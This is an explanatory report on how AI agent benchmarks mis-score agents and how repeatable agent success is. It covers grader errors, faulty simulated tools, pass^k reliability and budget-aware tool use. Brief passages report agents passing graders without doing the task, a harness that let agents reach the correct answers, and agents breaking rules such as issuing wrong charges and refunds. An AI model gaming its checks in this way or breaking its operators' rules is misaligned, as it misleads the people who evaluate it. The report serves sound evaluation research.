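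Zhu and colleagues also found that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some of its graders check only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply, regardless of what else the agent wrote. Others use a language model as the judge, which accepted an empty reply where the right answer was "N/A". Daniel Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, adds that the judge made mistakes on sums as simple as 45 + 8. OSWorld understated performance because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

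On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, repairs guided by the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents could pass many graders without doing the task, and that repairs sharply reduced this problem.

For graders that compare end states, the checklist has three requirements. The grader should accept every end state that a correct solution could produce. It should check parts of the environment that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial change can't match it.

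### How often a fail is wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these, 57 were desktop runs from OSWorld-Verified and 93 were web runs from AgentRewardBench, a public collection. The web runs used tasks from WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) and AssistantBench (questions answered from the live web). Each run included the agent's reasoning, its actions and screenshots.

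The researchers sorted the runs into genuine failures, false fails, broken tasks and unclear cases. A task counted as broken if the instruction was impossible to carry out, the reference answer was out of date, or the environment blocked the agent. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labelled all 150 runs independently. Two groups of people who had not seen the models' answers then labelled the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The human labels decided those 104 cases, by majority vote where the groups disagreed. For the other 46, the researchers kept the label both models had given.

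They judged 23 of the 150 fail verdicts wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10% to 22%). Sixteen were false fails (10.7% of the 150) and seven came from broken tasks (4.7%).

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Runs | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
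| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The benchmarks had different flaws. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of the five posts that each recommended a single book. AssistantBench depends on the live web, and one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. OSWorld's graders missed valid alternative solutions, and one task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

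WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, which fits the idea that checking database fields is safer than matching text. But its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks by reliability.

The overall rate also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers labelled, the share of the grader's verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. A reviewer who has only text logs will miss many of the grader's mistakes. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

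### What the errors do to a score

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 40. At the rates that Dong and colleagues found, about 4.28 of the 40 fails should be passes. Another 1.88 are broken tasks, which should not count at all. The corrected success rate is

$$\frac{60 + 0.107 \times 40}{100 - 0.047 \times 40} = \frac{64.28}{98.12} \approx 65.5\%$$

This figure is only an illustration. Dong and colleagues sampled failures, so they could not find any false passes, and the correction can only push the score up. Let *g* be the share of passes that are false. Then

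$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{60(1-g) + 4.28}{98.12}$$

The corrected rate is about 62.5% if 5% of the passes are false, and back to 60% if 9% are, so someone who knows only how often fails are wrong can't tell whether the published score is too low or too high. The error rates also vary between benchmarks, so applying the average to WorkArena, for example, would probably overcorrect.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every failure on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, rather than relying on rates taken from elsewhere. They ran GPT-5.5 on all the tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. They overturned a fail only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. Reviewers relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots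 and the results of actions, then on the final answer. The agent's own notes never outweighed that evidence.

| Setting | Original passes | Passes after review | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

The reviewers found 47 missed successes among 468 recorded fails, or 10.0%. That is close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found across five benchmarks, although the rate in their small WebArena sample was about twice as high. In one missed success, the agent found the driving time the user wanted but sent its final answer in a format the software rejected. The reviewers let another fail stand because the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it.

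The errors also changed the comparison between settings. With 15 steps, guidance made no difference to the original score but added three passes after review. With 25 steps, it added eight passes before review and six after. None of the corrected differences is statistically significant, and each setting had only one run per task. Still, the results show that a grader can make more mistakes on one agent than on another, which can change their ranking. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures too, so their corrected scores could also be too high.

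### Where the genuine failures began

Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that doomed each of the 122 genuine failures.

| Where the run went wrong | Runs | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that had no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missing or misjudging a check (4) |
| Planning | 43 (35.2%) | Going round in circles (20), departing from the instructions (18), relying on features that don't exist (5) |
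| Execution | 17 (13.9%) | Clicking in the wrong place (9), giving a tool invalid inputs (6), losing earlier information (2) |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 (11.5%) | |

The most common cause of genuine failures, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that changed nothing. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Similarly, in Gan and colleagues' best setting, 32 of 102 failures came mainly from scrolling up and down without learning anything new.

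Software can look for repeated actions on an unchanged screen and stop the run, which is fairly good news for an operations team. Dong and colleagues suggest such a detector but haven't tested one, and the detector would need to allow for pages that load slowly. A plan based on a misreading of the instructions is much harder to catch automatically.

The percentages are rough. Chance-corrected agreement between the two models was 0.71 on whether a verdict was right but only 0.41 on why a run had failed. The web runs come from a collection published in 2025, so newer agents may fail in different ways.

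### How often a pass is wrong

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked passes as well as fails. Three experts spent 89 hours in total reviewing 496 runs from four benchmarks in which agents use software tools. They disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate was lowest on the retail part of τ²-bench, at 9.8%, and highest on LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as the judge, at 30.5%.

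In the τ²-bench sample, 8 of the 112 verdicts were false fails and 3 were false passes. In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human and never used the return tool. The grader passed the run because the database hadn't changed and nothing in the scoring required a return. In one false fail, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader's expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations.

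The makers of *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) compared their grader with human judgement on a larger scale. The benchmark tests agents on live services that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Human reviewers gave 975 judgements on the runs of one model:

| | Reviewer judged it a success | Reviewer judged it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed it | 488 | 26 |
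| Grader failed it | 230 | 231 |

Reviewers confirmed 94.9% of the grader's passes but overturned half of its fails. The model's success rate was 52.7% according to the grader and 73.6% according to the reviewers. The makers say they chose to err on the side of strict grading, and they describe their scores as lower bounds on what agents can do.

The high share of confirmed passes depends partly on the model being good at the tasks. Let *p* be the share of runs that truly succeed, *a* the share of those successes that the grader passes, and *b* the share of failures that it also passes. The share of passes that are genuine is

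$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

In this study, *a* is 488/718, or about 0.68, and *b* is 26/257, or about 0.10. With *p* at 0.736, the formula gives the observed 95%. If a weaker agent truly succeeded on 20% of the tasks and the grader's error rates stayed the same, only 63% of its passes would be genuine. Evidence that a grader's passes are reliable for a strong agent therefore doesn't show that they are reliable for a weak one, or on much harder tasks.

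Researchers can also look for false passes by constructing wrong runs. Zhang and colleagues made near misses from the reference solution to each of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, for example by leaving out one required step or changing a value by one. On 89 tasks, the grader rejected every near miss and the empty run. On 33 tasks, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and it rejected an average of 53% of the near misses on these tasks. The grader never rejected a correct variation of the reference solution.

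Tests of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, confirmed that the graders of 27 either accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One of these graders checks a data-processing job by comparing five totals. It gave full marks to output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

Across six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that graders were more often too lenient than too strict, whereas the reviews of actual runs found more false fails than false passes. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues used constructed near misses, which show what mistakes a grader would let through but not how often agents make them. A lenient grader is still a concern for companies even if current agents rarely benefit from it, because the next agent may make different mistakes.

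Language models used as judges can give inconsistent or wrong verdicts. MCP-Atlas uses one judge for all its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave that judge identical input twice, at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected correct rewordings of the reference answer on 47. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports that its judge sometimes gave credit for empty outputs in pilot tests. LiveMCPBench's judge normally writes new scoring criteria for each run. In 23 complete runs of the same set-up, Vaghasiya and colleagues recorded scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the agent behaving differently each time, and the study can't separate this from variation in the judging.

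### Tools that report changes they never made

A grader can work as intended and still give a misleading result if the simulated tools are faulty. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether such tools do what their descriptions promise. For each tool, they listed the conditions for using it and the changes it should make, citing a source for each item where one existed. A program then called the tool in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the data before and after. The researchers confirmed each fault by reading the code. They audited 34 tools from four benchmarks and found that seven were faulty. They also found a fault in how one benchmark grades changes.

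The clearest case is MedAgentBench, the simulated health-record system that reports to the agent that its write succeeded although no record has changed. Half of its 300 tasks require the agent to make a change. The grader scores 60 of those 150 tasks from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also checks stored records, but it still uses the transcript as evidence of the write because there is no new record to check.

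The MedAgentBench paper reported success rates from 0% to 71.33% on these tasks for 12 models. According to the benchmark's makers, those rates count correct requests. A careful agent that looked up the record afterwards would find no change and could not know that the simulation was responsible.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification in the environment as a fault only if it misleads the agent. If a tool only simulates writes, for example, stating this in its description would fix the problem just as well as adding code that performs them.

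Another fault is in the telecom part of τ²-bench. The description of a tool for buying extra mobile data says that the phone line must be active, but someone had disabled the code for that check. An agent can therefore add data to a suspended line and bill the customer for it. None of the reference solutions does this, so the fault may never have affected a published score. To test the grader, the researchers constructed 1,120 runs that suspend a line, buy data for it and then reactivate it. The grader passed all of them until the researchers repaired the tool to refuse the purchase, after which it failed them all.

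AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions, has 25 tools that change something. At least five don't match their descriptions. One is described as removing a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still shows up in searches and daily listings.

The real number could be higher, because the automated check missed most of the faults the researchers planted to test it. They chose two of the four benchmarks because they already knew of faults in them, so the results don't show how common such faults are in general. In September 2026 they reported the problems to three of the four teams, but not to the fourth, which does not accept outside reports.

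### How benchmark makers have responded

Many developers repair their benchmarks or publish a checked subset. OSWorld-Verified is one example, and Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, has added many fixes from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's agent leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. The leaderboard's curated version, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. The excluded tasks include some whose answer keys break the airline's rules and some that require actions on dates that have already passed.

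A benchmark can still contain errors after developers have checked its tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and discarded 68.3% of them. The benchmark's makers drew the 500-task Verified version from the rest. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

Benchmark developers also now rely more on checking the environment's state. For τ²-bench, Sierra builds tasks from small actions whose effects a program can check, such as switching mobile data on. Every completed task leaves a measurable change, so an agent that does nothing can't pass. This safeguard doesn't yet cover the whole benchmark, as the airline tasks show.

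Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark that checks state first and uses a language model only to judge things like the quality of a reply. The model can't overturn a failed state check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts (95.5%), and the other 19 were all fails that the experts thought should have been passes. This supports the design, but the team was testing its own benchmark, on different tasks from those it had criticised.

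Some benchmark developers now test their graders before release. *Back to Basics* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, recorded people completing the tasks and made three test cases from each valid recording. The graders should pass the full recording, but fail an empty run and a copy of the recording without its last required step and answer. A person also reviewed 120 agent runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that all 30 runs passed by both of the benchmark's graders should pass.

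DynamicMCPBench has a reasonable case for strict grading, since a buyer who relies on a lower bound on an agent's success rate is less likely to be disappointed. But strict grading can distort comparisons between agents, because the grader may reject one agent's correct answers over their formatting. It also makes a benchmark less useful for deciding which tasks to hand over, because some of an agent's apparent weaknesses are grading errors.

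### Checks to run on any benchmark

Someone with access to a benchmark's environment and grader can test both before running an agent. The first five checks below are similar to ones Zhang and colleagues used, and the sixth follows from the audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues. The examples use the checkout incident.

| Check | What to do in the checkout job | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Start the environment, change nothing and run the grader | Fail |
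| Reference solution | Correct the address of the screening service | Pass |
| Near miss | Get orders through by switching fraud screening off | Fail |
| Different correct solution | Restore the old configuration | Pass |
| Repeated grading | Grade the same finished run three times | The same verdict each time |
| Reading back | Change a setting with the agent's tool, then read the stored setting | The new value is there |

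An agent that does nothing may pass a task where it should refuse, so the benchmark should report those tasks separately. If the reference solution fails, the local set-up may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found that reference solutions failed in their own environment on 22 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They excluded those tasks rather than counting them as benchmark errors.

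It is also worth reading a random sample of real runs, with screenshots where the agent used a screen. The sample should include both passes and fails, and the reviewer should judge each run before looking at the verdict. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* passes, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of false passes is about

$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

If a reviewer checks 30 passes and finds no errors, the false-pass rate could still be as high as about 11%. With 100 passes, it could be as high as about 4%. A buyer who can't run the benchmark can ask the vendor for the score of an agent that does nothing, the exact version of the tasks and grader, and the traces of a random sample of passes.

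## Whether the agent succeeds every time and under changed conditions

A sound grader can establish that an agent completed a task once. An operations team also needs to know whether the agent would succeed if the same fault recurred, or if the ticket were worded differently and a tool timed out. A success rate from a single run per task under fixed conditions doesn't measure either kind of reliability.

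### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A steady agent always solves the same 80 and never solves the other 20. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

They differ on pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, and on pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Evaluators average both over the tasks. With five attempts, the results are:

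| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97% | 0.8⁵ ≈ 32.8% |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. The paper argues that pass@k, which researchers already used to test code generation, suits work with a good way of recognising a correct result. For example, a programmer can generate five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests. In customer service, each customer gets one attempt, so pass^k is more relevant. It is also the better measure for the checkout job, because every failed attempt changes a live system.

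To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes *c*. The estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51%, but with so few runs, cubing overestimates pass^3 on average.

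For an agent with average success rate *p*, the true pass^k lies between *p^k* and *p*. It equals *p^k* if the agent has the same chance of solving every task, as with the erratic agent, and *p* if the agent always or never solves each task. A reader who knows both *p* and pass^k can therefore tell which of these cases an agent resembles.

Two agents can fail equally often but differ in pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Suppose two agents each fail one in five attempts across the same 100 tasks. The steady agent fails the same 20 tasks every time, while the erratic agent has a one-in-five chance of failing any task, which gives it a lower pass^k. A company can find the steady agent's 20 failures in testing and give those tasks to people. It can't do that with the erratic agent, although trying again usually works if somebody notices the failure and it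 did no damage.

### Repeated runs since 2024

In 2024 the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4o, passed 61% of tau-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8, the average chance of passing the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If the agent had had a 61% chance of passing each task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been fairly dependable on some tasks. Part of the variation between attempts came from the model that simulated the customer, which worded its messages differently each time.

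More recent agents succeed more often, but their success rates still drop when they must succeed repeatedly at the same task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench's retail tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in business software, includes a test in which one agent attempted every task three times.

| Test | Average success | *k* | pass^k | pass^k if every task were equally uncertain |
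|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tau-bench retail (2024) | 61% | 8 | About 25% | 2% |
| 32-billion-parameter model, τ²-bench retail (2026) | 81.6% | 4 | 56.1% | 44.3% |
| One agent, CRM-Agent-Bench (2026) | 85.5% | 3 | 78.2% | 62.6% |

The rows differ in their tasks and values of *k*, so they don't measure progress. All three agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. The agent on CRM-Agent-Bench passed 434 tasks every time. Its average implies that it passed about a third of its attempts at the other 121 tasks, and that at least 61 of those tasks had both passes and failures.

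*Divergent Paths* (2026) gives more direct evidence from three models that attempted each of 200 τ²-bench tasks 50 times. The researchers had already screened the tasks with one of the models. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 tasks, or about half the set, had at least one pass and one fail, though a single unlucky run in 50 is enough to put a task in this group.

A stable overall score is weak evidence that an agent can repeat its successes on individual tasks. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, simulated 100 scenarios five times with three models and found that the models' results stayed consistent. The paper reasonably uses this finding to support the benchmark's aggregate results. But an agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task would also look stable on a large benchmark. On 2,500 tasks, its score would usually stay within two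 points of 80%, even though it might fail any given task on the next run.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The broadest test of repeated and altered runs appears in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The test used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that have no known errors.

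The study has twelve measures in four groups, which the researchers took from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar resource use | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Five paraphrases of each instruction; tool faults injected with probability 0.2 per call; altered tool interfaces |
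| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | GPT-4o reads the trace and lists violations |

The paraphrases contained typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of ordinary users. The injected faults included timeouts, server errors and refused connections. The researchers altered interfaces by renaming fields or changing formats, for example by writing a departure time of 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

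**Outcome consistency.** Let *s* be the share of its runs on a task that the agent passes. The measure averages a simple function of *s* over all the tasks:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{tasks}}\left[(2s-1)^2\right]$$

The steady agent scores 1, because its share is always 1 or 0. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. That is its score with a very large number of runs. With *K* runs per task, chance raises the expected result to

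$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With five runs, the erratic agent would therefore average about 0.49, and an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would average 0.20. Scores at the low end of the scale therefore make agents look somewhat better than they are.

**Fault robustness.** This is the agent's success rate with injected faults, divided by its normal success rate and capped at 1:

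$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers use the same ratio for paraphrased instructions and altered interfaces.

**Calibration.** The researchers sort results into *B* groups by the agent's stated confidence. Group *b* contains $n_b$ of the *N* results, with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$:

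$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert$$

If the steady agent and the erratic agent both reported 80% confidence on every task, both would score 1, but the steady agent's reports would not help identify the 20 tasks it can't do. The study therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

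**Safety.** Let $S_{\text{comp}}$ be the share of tasks without a violation. Each task with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst one, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity on those tasks. The combined score is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, broke at least one rule on almost two-thirds of the airline tasks, according to its Princeton page. The page lists scores of 0.359 for compliance and 0.300 for harm, so the model's safety score is 1 − (1 − 0.359) × (1 − 0.300) ≈ 0.55.

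The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm on 1% of tasks and breaks no rules on the rest would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers treat safety as a separate requirement so that better results elsewhere can't offset a decline in safety.

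### What the study found

Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that tau-bench's small set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while agents can go wrong in many more ways on GAIA.

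Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Token use and running costs also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA.

Most agents coped well with tool faults, with 12 of the 15 on the tracker scoring at least 0.95 for fault robustness. Only two score that high for paraphrased instructions, where results range from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a slight misreading on GAIA can lead an agent to run a completely different web search, while tau-bench's tools leave less room for this.

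The fault results may partly reflect a mild test. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, then at a 20% fault rate an agent received an error on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent making ten calls would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any error. A tool that stays down for an hour is a harder test, and a more realistic one for someone repairing a broken system.

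Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, setting aside the tasks a model was least confident about worked little better, for most models, than setting aside tasks at random. A company therefore couldn't rely on these agents' confidence to decide which tickets to send to an engineer.

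The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on tau-bench.

### How much the study can support

The evidence covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single harness for each. In the StarHarness experiments, changing the harness alone raised success rates by tens of points, and harness changes might affect consistency just as much. GPT-4o judged safety, and people did not validate its judgments. The researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum where they could, which probably makes agents look more consistent than in ordinary use. They couldn't do this for reasoning models, so comparisons of consistency between reasoning models and other models are not entirely fair.

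The tracker also documents two errors corrected since the first version of the study. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the GAIA harness let agents access the correct answers, for example through online copies of the benchmark. Figures from the earlier version therefore cannot be compared with the current ones.

The reliability measures depend on the success rate, although Rabanser and colleagues present them as independent of it. An agent that always fails, for example, is perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku passes only 20.5% of the airline tasks, yet has an outcome consistency of 0.76 and a perfect score for fault robustness. If an agent had the same chance of passing every task, its outcome consistency would be 0.64 at a 10% success rate, zero at 50%, and 0.64 at 90%. So an agent can become less consistent as its success rate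 rises from low to middling. Reliability may have improved slowly partly for this reason and partly because robustness scores were already too close to 1 to rise much. The study is good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee repeatable results, but weaker evidence about how fast reliability is improving.

The researchers also respond to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, and the problem shrinks as agents approach that point. At an average success rate of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, but at 99% it must be between 95% and 99%. They reply that agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks and that benchmarks keep getting harder. Terminal-Bench's developers, for example, responded to saturated tasks with a harder version 3.0, on which the best agents score about 34%.

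That answer is convincing for difficult work. For a narrow, routine job that an agent already completes 99% of the time, the success rate may be nearly enough if conditions stay the same. Even for such a job, the rate doesn't show whether the agent would still succeed if somebody reworded the request.

### Simple questions, asked sixteen times

The Princeton study includes no model released after May 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but on questions rather than agent tasks. The exam has 544 simple questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names or layout. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked every question six times and gave the models no tools.

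Their strictest measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k to all the variants. It is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers altogether:

$$\text{family pass}^{\wedge}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass}^{\wedge}4_{\,j}$$

where *j* numbers the questions in the family. These are the results for four of the 18 models in the main comparison:

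| Model | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves almost exactly like the steady agent. Its first three scores are nearly equal, so it gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent. Across the models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the other half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

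Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of their four variants. The model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. An evaluator who picked one variant at random from such a family and repeated only that one would miss the weakness three times out of four.

These results don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 16 correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, but the researchers didn't test this. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for agents that work from screenshots. The exam doesn't test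 whether an agent would catch such a mistake on the next screen or act on it.

### Testing the checkout job repeatedly

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on the definition of failure or the operating conditions for agents in general, because an agent may encounter almost any website, tool or instruction. A shop can specify both more easily for its own checkout incidents. It can define failure as, for example, orders still failing after 15 minutes or fraud screening being off, and list the agent's tools and permissions.

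The shop can then vary the incident as well as repeat it. The ticket could come from a hurried colleague who leaves out the time of the failure. The log could use another date format, the faulty setting could belong to a different service, and the monitoring tool could stay unavailable for the whole run. If the agent fails on only one of these versions, the shop knows to keep incidents of that kind for its engineers.

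Five successful runs of one version are not much evidence. An agent with a true success rate of only 55% would pass all five about one time in 20. The agent would have to succeed 59 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 95%. Few teams will do that for every incident, so it makes sense to concentrate the runs on incidents where a failure would be expensive. Pan and colleagues add that a team should retest the affected parts after changing the model, prompt, tools or workflow, since the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

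## What the work costs in steps, tokens, tool calls and human time

A shop that knows how often an agent repairs its checkout still has to decide whether the repairs are worth the cost. The shop pays for the model's tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for), any tools that charge per call, and the time of the engineer who checks the result or takes over after a failure. The engineer's time is often the largest expense, but published benchmark costs cover at most the tokens and tools.

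### Caps, bills and stated budgets

People use the word "budget" for three things. A cap is a limit that the harness enforces, whether or not the agent knows about it. For example, ITBench-AA stops a run after 100 turns, and OSWorld 2.0 normally stops one after 500 steps. A bill is the amount a run actually used. A stated budget is an amount that the agent knows in advance and must plan within.

Suppose the shop allows 20 tool calls for the checkout job. An agent that knows the limit might check the latest configuration changes first and save a few calls for a test order and a possible reversal, while one that doesn't might still be reading logs when the harness stops it. That failure would show only that the agent normally uses more calls than the limit allows, and a bill would show only what it normally spends. To find out whether an agent can plan its tool use, an evaluator has to tell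 it the limit, and preferably repeat the task with a larger and a smaller one.

Several recent benchmarks let the agent see its budget. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives the agent one allowance of actions for a whole set of problems and shows how many remain throughout the run. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent can look up its remaining time and API allowance, and the run stops when either runs out. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares budgets that appear only in the prompt with budgets that software also enforces.

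### Whether agents use a budget they know about

Showing an agent its remaining budget can help a little. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had used and had left. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Without the count, raising the limit from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%, and each question cost 9.9 cents at the higher limit. With the count, the agent reached 12.8% at the limit of 10, for 6.8 cents per question.

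Across three models and three benchmarks, the count raised accuracy by one to three points. The software also gave the agent advice on using its tools at different budget levels, so some of the gain may come from that.

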